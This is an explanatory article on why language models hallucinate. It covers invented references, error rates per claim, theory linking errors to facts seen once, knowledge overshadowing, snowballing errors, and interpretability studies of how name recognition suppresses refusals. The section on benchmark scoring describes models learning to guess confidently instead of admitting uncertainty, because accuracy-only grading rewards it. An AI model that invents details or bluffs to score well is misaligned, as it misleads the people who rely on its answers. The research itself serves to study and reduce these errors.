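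Authors were the least accurate field for all nine models. One likely reason is that a list of names gives more chances for error than a year does. If a model gets each of five names right with probability 0.7, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Rao and Callison-Burch found a milder version of this effect with search. In the subset they used to compare the two, accuracy fell from 90.7% for the first author's surname to 79.6% for all surnames, mainly because models left out co-authors.

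Naser found that unverified citations named fewer authors than verified ones (an average of 1.81, compared with 2.07) and used "et al." much less often (5%, compared with 22%). A classifier that used only the text of each citation distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.876. Its AUROC averaged 0.834 on citations from models that Naser had excluded from its training data.

Even with search, about half of the references that Rao and Callison-Burch collected had at least one error. Most errors were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of the applicable fields, got 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8%, and took 1.0% from another paper or version. Errors also tended to occur together in the same references. A reference had about eight fields to check on average, so if errors were independent, only about 23% of references would have been fully correct, but 50.9% were.

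Nearly two thirds of the 1,372 flawed references had just one or two faulty fields, and only 14 had three or more fields from a different source. Complete inventions were unlikely in this test because the models already had a real title and author. The test measures how well they fill in the remaining details, which depended heavily on how well known the paper was. Models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. For page numbers, accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 41.4%.

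### References that recur

False references tend to vary from one run to the next, as the drug target did in the sotorasib example, while real ones recur. Naser used this to build two filters that need no database. One keeps a citation only if several models produce it:

| Models that gave the same title | Share that matched a real paper |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

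The other filter repeats the request three times with a single model. Of the citations that appeared in at least two runs, 88.9% matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once. Both filters discard some real papers. For example, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave were real.

The filters may work less well in ordinary use. In part of the audit, Naser gave models a list of candidate papers and told them to pick five. Judging by the number of topics and repetitions, this task produced about as many responses as open requests for references, and the total of 69,557 citations appears to include both. If the listed papers were real, models that chose the same ones would agree on real papers without having to remember them. Including these responses would also make each model's error rate too low as an estimate of its unaided recall.

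The design also cannot support Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when asked for them. The 3,030 responses to questions that did not request references contained no citations, but the instructions for those questions told the models not to cite anything.

Agreement between models also mostly shows that a title exists. A citation with the right title and year but false authors would pass Naser's check, so it would count as a success for either filter.

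A false reference can also recur if it was already in circulation. One of the NeurIPS references credits Z. Zhu and five other people with a nonexistent 2022 conference paper called "Neuralrgb-d". Ansari found exactly the same reference in the first version of a 2024 preprint by Beltran and colleagues on endoscopic imaging. Later versions corrected it.

Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from the preprint during training and reproduced it, and calls this "contamination inheritance". That is possible, but there are simpler explanations. Someone may have copied the reference from the preprint's bibliography, or both groups may have used the same model and got the same invented reference. Ansari offers no evidence from training data to show which explanation is correct.

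If Ansari is right, the model recalled its source accurately and the source was wrong. Other models trained on the same preprint might give the same reference, and their agreement would make it look more trustworthy. Ansari counts this case among the 66 total fabrications, and we can't tell from the output alone how many of the others also came from errors in their sources.

### Errors in longer answers

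Biographies and explanations have no fixed fields, so testers count errors by atomic claim instead. FActScore, a test from 2023, does this for biographies, and LongFact does it for answers about concepts and objects. OpenAI reported results on both when it released GPT-5 in 2025. The columns below show the error rate of gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The first column comes from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and the second from its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

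| Type of answer | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search helped most with biographies, which consist largely of names, dates and places. Without search, all seven OpenAI models in the comparison did worst on biographies, with error rates between 3.7% and 37.7%.

Rates in everyday use can be higher. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which uses requests from real ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. Responses from gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims, and 4.8% of the responses had at least one major error.

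Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had annotators read 800 responses from real chats recorded in 2023. The annotators found hallucinations in 31.4%, but this figure includes responses that contradicted themselves or did not address the question. About 20% of the responses contradicted known facts.

A low error rate per claim can still affect many answers. If each claim has probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

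1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven claims has about a 7% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with fifty has about a 39% chance. A longer answer is therefore more likely to contain an error, and the error has more true claims around it.

It is less clear whether real errors spread out in this way. According to figures that the news site Aigazine reported from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. For answers with seven or eight claims, the formula gives 5.5% to 6.2%, which suggests that the errors were scattered. But for gpt-5-thinking in the production test, the same calculation gives about 29%, far above the 4.8% of responses that had a major error. Most of the wrong claims in that test must have been either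 minor or concentrated in a few responses. Even so, probably few responses were false throughout, because the average one contained seven correct claims.

Error rates continued to fall in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this on three sets of difficult prompts, one of them covering medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial reduction from GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra was also less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI chose these prompts because earlier models did badly on them, so the results show progress between models but don't measure how often users encounter errors.

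Language models still make many errors on hard questions with short answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on one such test, *100Q-Hard*, the model was correct 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time. If the rest of its answers were wrong, it answered about 27% of the questions incorrectly, roughly twice as often as it expressed doubt.

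## How a model fills the gaps around a true fact

Models had particular trouble with biographies and references to recent papers. Here a model has usually learned something about the subject, but less than the answer needs.

### One answer, token by token

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. None of the chatbots searched the web.

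| Model | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | CMU | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT | 2007 |

The dissertation dates from 2001, and all three titles are wrong. The answers name three universities, so at least two of those are wrong as well.

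GPT-4o's answer opens with "Adam Tauman Kalai's Ph.D. dissertation". The model correctly added the middle name, which the question had left out. Kalai signs his papers with it, so the model had many chances to learn it. The answer continues with "(completed in". A year nearly always follows those words, so the model gives years almost all of the probability for what comes next. If it has also learned roughly when Kalai began publishing, it will give most of that probability to years around 2000, even if it hasn't learned the dissertation's date. It produced 2002, which is one year off.

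The sentence needs a university after "at" and a title after "is entitled". Boosting and online algorithms are standard topics in machine learning, so they suit a dissertation by someone in that field.

This account is a reconstruction, because nobody has published the probabilities behind the answer, but experiments on how models learn support it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial facts first learned the overall statistics of the answers, then stopped improving for a while before learning facts about individuals. A model in the first stage can give a typical value for any person, but that value is rarely correct. As soon as the models learned about individuals, they also became overconfident about individuals who were not in the training data.

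Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for differences between recalling and guessing inside an older model, Llama2-7B-chat. They chose facts that the model got right with one wording of the question and wrong with another. The model computes each prediction in 32 layers, and the researchers translated its state after each layer into token probabilities. Correct answers mostly emerged around the 20th layer. Wrong ones appeared earlier, often from the first layers onward, as if later layers had never replaced an initial guess. The correct answer ranked first at some layer in about 78% of cases when the output was right and 31% when it was wrong. The wrong outputs included evasions and irrelevant remarks as well as false names, so the pattern is not specific to invention.

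### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, which means no one can work it out from other facts about the person. A model can learn the patterns of spelling and grammar from other examples, but it can learn a birthday only if the training data include it. Kalai and colleagues use this difference to predict which errors a model will make, even if its training data contain no mistakes.

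Their proof connects writing to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Then make a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set. The theorem states that

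err ≥ 2 × err_test − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_test is the share of test items it misjudges. For birthdays |*V*|/|*E*| is small, because every person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it misjudges about half the test, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

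A method due to Alan Turing can estimate how often a model will be asked about a birthday missing from its training data. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training data contain a billion statements of birthdays, and 200 million are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same distribution will be about people whose birthday never appeared. A model that guesses will be right for about one in 365 of these, so about 19.9% of all its answers will be wrong guesses.

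The formal bound subtracts some small corrections. With *s* for the share of facts seen once and *N* for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For the example, this gives 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ, or about 0.19 − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would exceed 0.9 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

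In this result, the facts a model has seen once serve only to estimate how many facts it has not seen at all. The result does not mean that models get facts wrong if they have seen them once.

The idea comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which did not cover questions or the option of declining to answer. Miao and Kearns tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). In their simulations, the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate, as the δ in the formula would suggest.

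According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), the bound can be used to estimate hallucination rates from simple counts in the training data if the model is well calibrated. Chatbots often aren't, because training after the text-prediction stage can disturb calibration. A model can also avoid errors by giving up calibration, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

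The theory does not easily explain false references, the errors that researchers have counted most carefully. Few references should appear only once, because authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge this and suggest that the errors come from how models store what they learn, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means that facts seen once probably don't explain most false references. The theorem also treats an answer with one false detail and an answer with ten as the same error, so it does not predict how many answers will mix true and false details.

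### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful and accurate, and this training could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer.

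Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 70 | 30 | 70 | −20 |
| Decline when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

If each error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a guess is worthwhile only if its chance *p* of being right is above *t*, because its expected score, *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), is positive only then. The penalty of 3 corresponds to *t* = 0.75.

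Nine of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", including MuSR, the test that the faulty NeurIPS reference was meant to cite. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also makes far more errors, answering more than three quarters of the questions wrongly. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, so it favours an answer that adds invented details to a true fact over one that stops at the fact.

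In 2026 Kalai and colleagues showed how scoring by accuracy alone can make an improvement look like a setback. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, and GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. When each error lost a point, the same change raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who compared models only by accuracy would have rejected the change. The researchers changed the scoring of finished models and did not train any under different rules, so the experiment shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from it.

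### Real countries and invented fathers

Models decline to answer some questions more readily than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that this depends partly on the relation the question is about, such as a landmark's country or a person's father.

Inside a model, a name corresponds to a vector, a long list of numbers. For some relations, one simple formula converts the vector of almost any subject into something close to the vector of the right answer:

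**ô** = *W***s** + **b**

Here **s** is the subject's vector, such as that of the Eiffel Tower, and **ô** is the predicted vector for the answer, in this case France. The matrix *W* and the vector **b** are the same for every subject of the relation. Mathematicians call such a formula an affine map. Lu and colleagues fitted one for each relation to three quarters of their subject–answer pairs and tested it on the rest. Their measure of linearity is

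Δcos = average of [cos(**ô**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)]

where **o** is the vector of the true answer and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A high Δcos means that the formula brings the subject's vector much closer to the answer's.

They then made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about them. None of the subjects was supposed to exist, so any definite answer counted as a hallucination. The more linear the relation, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations between .58 and .84. The correlation was .90 for a model with 24 billion parameters and .58 for one with 123 billion.

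Lu and colleagues also examined wrong answers about real subjects. Linearity predicted whether these answers were real things of the right type, with correlations of .75 to .82.

| Relation | Δcos | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's country | 0.94 | Tedoso Hall (made up) | United States |
| Star's constellation | 0.92 | Bolo-03459 (made up) | Scorpius |
| Product's maker | 0.92 | iISO flash shoe (real) | Nike |
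| Person's father | 0.69 | Yehudi Menuhin (real) | Salomon Menuhin |
| Company's CEO | 0.62 | Dalete Systems (made up) | Golan Vekstein |

Scorpius and Nike exist, but the judging model found no publicly known Salomon Menuhin. The proposed explanation is that the formula for a linear relation leads to the region where the model represents a type of answer, such as countries, even if the subject is unknown. The model then has a plausible answer, which may outweigh any familiarity signal, the internal activity that shows whether it recognises a name. When a relation has no such formula, the model more often declines to answer, and when it does answer, it more often makes up a name.

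The evidence for this is correlational, because Lu and colleagues did not alter the internal map to see whether the answers changed. Relations also differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. There are only about 200 countries, so a guessed country will always be real, whereas a guessed first name and surname can easily belong to no one. When the researchers checked for differences in how concentrated the possible answers are, linearity still helped to predict the results, but they say they could not fully separate the two explanations. Answers about real subjects were also more accurate for linear relations, so the structure that may encourage guessing seems to help when the model has learned the fact.

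### Two true statements, one false answer

A model can also give a false answer when its training data contain the true one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo, a model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are leading AI scientists but men. The model had answered the "AI scientist" part of the request and ignored "female". This is *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a more common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares part of its wording.

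*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Suppose the training data contain many true statements that name Kim as a famous politician in North Korea, and a few that name a real singer. Apart from the names, the statements differ only in the word "politician" or "singer". If the model gives that word too little weight, it completes the sentence about a singer with Kim's name, producing a false statement made entirely from parts of true ones.

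The paper measures this with a *relative hallucination rate*:

R = HR / RR

The recall rate (RR) is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the common question, here "Kim Jong Un" for the question about the politician. The hallucination rate (HR) is the probability that it gives the same answer to the rare question, about the singer. If RR is 90% and HR is 45%, R is 0.5.

Two properties of the training statements affect R. *Relative popularity*, P = *m*/*n*, compares the number of common statements, *m*, with the number of rare ones, *n*. With 500 statements about the politician and 5 about singers, P is 100. *Relative length* compares the whole prompt with the part that sets the rare question apart:

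L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens

In the North Korean case, "singer" is the only distinguishing token, and "A", "famous", "in", "North", "Korea" and "is" are shared, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. With "opera singer" in the prompt instead, and one token per word, L would fall to (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and the model should be less likely to lose the distinction.

Zhang and colleagues found that R grew in a straight line with the logarithm of P, of L and of model size S:

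R(P) = α log(P/P₀)  R(L) = β log(L/L₀)  R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the values marked with a zero are constants estimated from the data. Under this log-linear law, raising P from 10 to 100 adds as much to R as raising it from 1 to 10. The law can hold only within a range, because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had already reached 100% at a popularity ratio of 100 to 1.

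To control P and L exactly, the researchers trained models on artificial statements made of random tokens. They found the same pattern in models with up to 13 billion weights that they trained further on sentences about invented facts. They also developed a text-generation method that finds neglected words in a prompt and shifts the output away from the dominant answer, and they report that it improved accuracy by 27.9% on their own overshadowing test. This result supports the explanation more directly than the correlations do, because the method changes the supposed cause. But real training data express the same fact in so many ways that P and L are hard to calculate for an ordinary question.

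Both papers conclude that larger models overshadow more. The 2024 results for Pythia, a family of models that differ in size, give only weak support:

| Pythia model | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
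| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The average rises by less than five percentage points while model size increases more than seventeenfold, and the separate columns show no steady trend. Model families such as Pythia and Llama differ more from each other, but they also differ in their original training. The 2025 paper fits a clearer trend with size, though its largest model is small by current standards. Overall factual error rates have fallen a great deal in newer commercial models. Those rates cover all kinds of error, and better training may have offset the effect of size, so the decline doesn't refute the claim. It is still a reason not to extend the law to models far larger than those tested.

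### Popular wrong answers

If common facts displace rare ones, wrong answers should tend to be better known than right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested six models on who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Between 40% and 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, depending on the topic. Between 20% and 40% appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer did. For example, a film's producer might appear with it in more articles than its director does.

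The tendency is less general than the paper's summary suggests. These are the medians for GPT-3.5:

| Question | Popularity of wrong answer | Popularity of correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Player's birthplace | 186 | 75 |
| Song's performer | 39 | 31.5 |
| Film's director | 5 | 21 |

For films, the typical wrong answer was much more obscure than the right one. The players' birthplaces fit the theory best. The model often gave the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with 79% for films. A large city is a reasonable guess when a model has learned little about individual players.

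Popularity also affected confidence, which Ni and colleagues measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens. For films and songs, models were generally more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared alongside the subject of the question. This was not true of birthplaces, perhaps because players and cities seldom appear together.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that fame did not explain the errors of newer models. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which one is meant. For example, one question describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and gives Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5%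 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had helped write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

In 61.3% of the questions, the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one, yet every model made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 erred on 8.2% of them and on 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models followed associations between particular people and particular awards, jobs or fields, rather than simply preferring famous names. They could not measure these associations because the companies do not publish their training data.

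The two studies can both be right because they set different tasks. Ni and colleagues asked open questions, where a model has to produce a name and is more likely to produce a well-known one. Hu and colleagues supplied both names, and the model had to rule one out. A model will have learned more about Einstein than about an obscure physicist, including the fact that rules Einstein out, so fame can make the error easier to avoid in Hu and colleagues' task.

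Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts separately. More than half of GPT-5.2's errors were on questions where it answered both of these separate questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model configurations made no errors. Missing knowledge therefore can't account for all the mistakes, and a model may give a false answer about a fact it states correctly when asked about that fact alone.

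### Mistakes that build on mistakes

An invented detail becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied the consequences in two older models, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked GPT-4 whether New Hampshire had ever had a US senator who studied at the University of Pennsylvania, and it answered yes and named John P. Hale. Hale did represent New Hampshire, but when the researchers asked GPT-4 in a new session whether he had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it answered that he had gone to Bowdoin.

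The answer had begun with "Yes", so the next sentence had to name somebody. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave a yes or no as their first word more than 95% of the time, before producing any reasoning. In another case, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it said no. Across 1,500 questions about senators, prime numbers and flight connections, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications as false when shown them in isolation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

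Telling the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and reduced the others, because the models then reasoned before answering. Many current models do this by default, so this particular problem matters less than it did. But in a long answer, an early false claim can still influence later ones.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in long answers from the Qwen3 family of models. A claim was more likely to be false if the previous claim was false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion weights. Because hard topics could produce runs of errors without snowballing, Chakrabarti repeated the analysis using only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained.

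He also intervened while the models were writing. Where a model's probabilities diverged sharply from a stronger model's, he made the gap between them more even across candidate tokens without changing its average. In six models, this cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result suggests that early choices cause later errors, although some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

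Chakrabarti's figures support a narrower claim than his conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The chance of a false claim after a true one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the 8-billion-weight model. Multiplying by the factors above puts the chance of a false claim after another false one at about 80% and 50%, so the larger model was less likely to continue an error. On one set of questions, the share of false claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end in the smallest model, and from 11% to about 28% in the largest, which has 32 billion weights. The largest model's answers got worse faster but were still more accurate at the end than the smallest model's were at the start.

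## Why recognising a name does not stop the invention

Developers train chatbots to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer. Researchers have traced part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or declines, and much of it depends on whether the model recognises the name in the question. This makes the mechanism a poor safeguard against answers that mix true facts with invented details, because those answers are often about familiar names.

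### Signals for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside two versions of Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, for signs that the models recognised a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

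They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns *features*, and many of them correspond to a recognisable idea. The state **x** at a given token is roughly

**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

Each **d** is the direction of one feature, each *a* is the strength of that feature (usually zero), and **b** is a constant.

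Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Some features in the middle layers scored well on all four kinds of name. One responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and to slightly altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

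These features also affect whether the model answers. When the researchers added more of the unknown-name feature to the internal state, the chat version of the smaller Gemma declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the weights so the model could no longer produce the feature, it declined far less often. Adding the known-name feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

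The features came from the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, so the recognition signal existed before chat training. Chat training then seems to have linked that signal to declining to answer.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features and traced how the features raised or lowered one another. In one test, they asked about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. Haiku answered "Pickleball" when given the start of a sentence about his sport as plain text, but its reply as a chatbot was an apology that it could find no record of him.

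The apology came from "can't answer" features, which are active by default whenever a user asks a question. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers increased the activity of these known-name features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

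Recognition can remove the refusal even when the model has no reliable answer to the question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The author and the paper are both real, and only the link between them is invented. Lindsey and colleagues' account of the error has four steps:

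1. The question activates the "can't answer" features, as any question would.
2. Karpathy's name activates known-name and known-answer features, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's did.
3. Those features suppress the refusal, so the model starts an answer.
4. The answer now needs a title, and a well-known paper on deep learning suits a deep learning researcher.

Suppressing the known-name and known-answer features reactivated the "can't answer" features, and with enough suppression Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

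The circuit is only part of the explanation. The interventions had to be strong to have an effect, and raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from the roughly one in four prompts for which their method gave satisfying results.

### Famous athletes with invented titles

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (July 2026), Brzezinka tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, and measured recognition and accuracy on the same names. Brzezinka collected 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones for each of four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Each prompt asked in Polish for one sentence saying who or what the name was.

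Brzezinka measured the models' internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. One of the two main measures shows how far a few neurons dominate a layer. If *a*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, its share is

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / (*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …)

and the measure is the sum of the squared shares. With ten equally active neurons and the rest silent, each share is 0.1 and the sum is 0.1. With a thousand, it is 0.001. The other measure is the entropy of the shares, which is high when activity is widely spread.

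Familiar names tended to produce more concentrated activity. The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and at every model size. It also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, at 0.97 to 1.00, so the odd spelling of made-up names can't explain the result.

Each model also answered the question about each athlete five times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers about the famous athletes under a strict and a lenient rule. The last three columns show how many of the 42 famous athletes met each standard.

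| Bielik model | AUROC, famous vs invented athletes | All five answers correct (strict) | All five correct (lenient) | At least three correct (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.95 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The small models mostly failed the strict test by identifying a person correctly and then adding invented achievements. For example, a model might correctly identify Robert Lewandowski as a footballer but add a world championship he never won.

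The strict column exaggerates the problem. The strict judge made no allowance for answers cut off by the 64-token limit, and the software recorded any unreadable verdict as "incorrect". The strict standard also required five correct answers out of five, which a model that is right 80% of the time would achieve for only about a third of athletes (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The lenient rule allowed omissions and cut-off answers but still penalised significant invented achievements. Under this rule, the largest model was right at least three times out of five for all but one athlete. The gap between recognition and accuracy is therefore clearest in the smallest model, which met even this lenient standard for fewer than half of the athletes.

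The Bielik models almost never declined to answer. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, 840 of them about people who don't exist, a second judging model found one hedged answer and two refusals, both from the largest model. The models' internal activity distinguished invented names from real ones almost perfectly, yet they wrote biographies for the invented athletes.

Bielik hardly ever declines to answer, so there is rarely a refusal for a familiar name to switch off. This makes the study limited evidence about the mechanism in Haiku. It shows that a model can recognise a name and still be inaccurate about it, but not that recognition causes invention.

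Asking for one sentence did not rule out refusals, though it may have discouraged them. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. It passed the strict test for only 7 of the 42 famous athletes, and for at least 28 of the others it attempted an answer at least once but failed the test. This fits the Haiku account better, although some athletes who are famous in Poland may have been only vaguely familiar to Gemma.

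### Turning recognition up and down

A companion study by Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, changed the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B directly. Brzezinka averaged the model's internal states for famous athletes at one layer and subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction **d** from unfamiliar to familiar. While the model wrote its answers, the software changed each state **h** at that layer to

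**h** + α × rms(**h**) × **d**

where rms(**h**) is the root mean square of the 3,840 numbers in **h**. A positive α makes the name more familiar to the model and a negative one makes it less so.

| Athletes | Change to the signal | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Lowered (α = −24) | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure | Raised (α = +8) | 81% | 0% |
| Invented | Raised (α = +8) | 64% | 0% |

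When the signal was raised, Gemma wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal in Polish and often turned the output into gibberish, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general.

The experiment shows that the signal can control refusals, but not that it normally does. At α = −24, the change is about 39% as long as the state, and the software applied it throughout the answer, not just while the model was reading the name. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it. In the unaltered model, the famous athletes that Gemma declined to describe were mostly those with a weaker familiarity signal, which is some evidence that the signal normally affects refusals. Among obscure and invented athletes, however, the signal did not predict which ones Gemma would decline.

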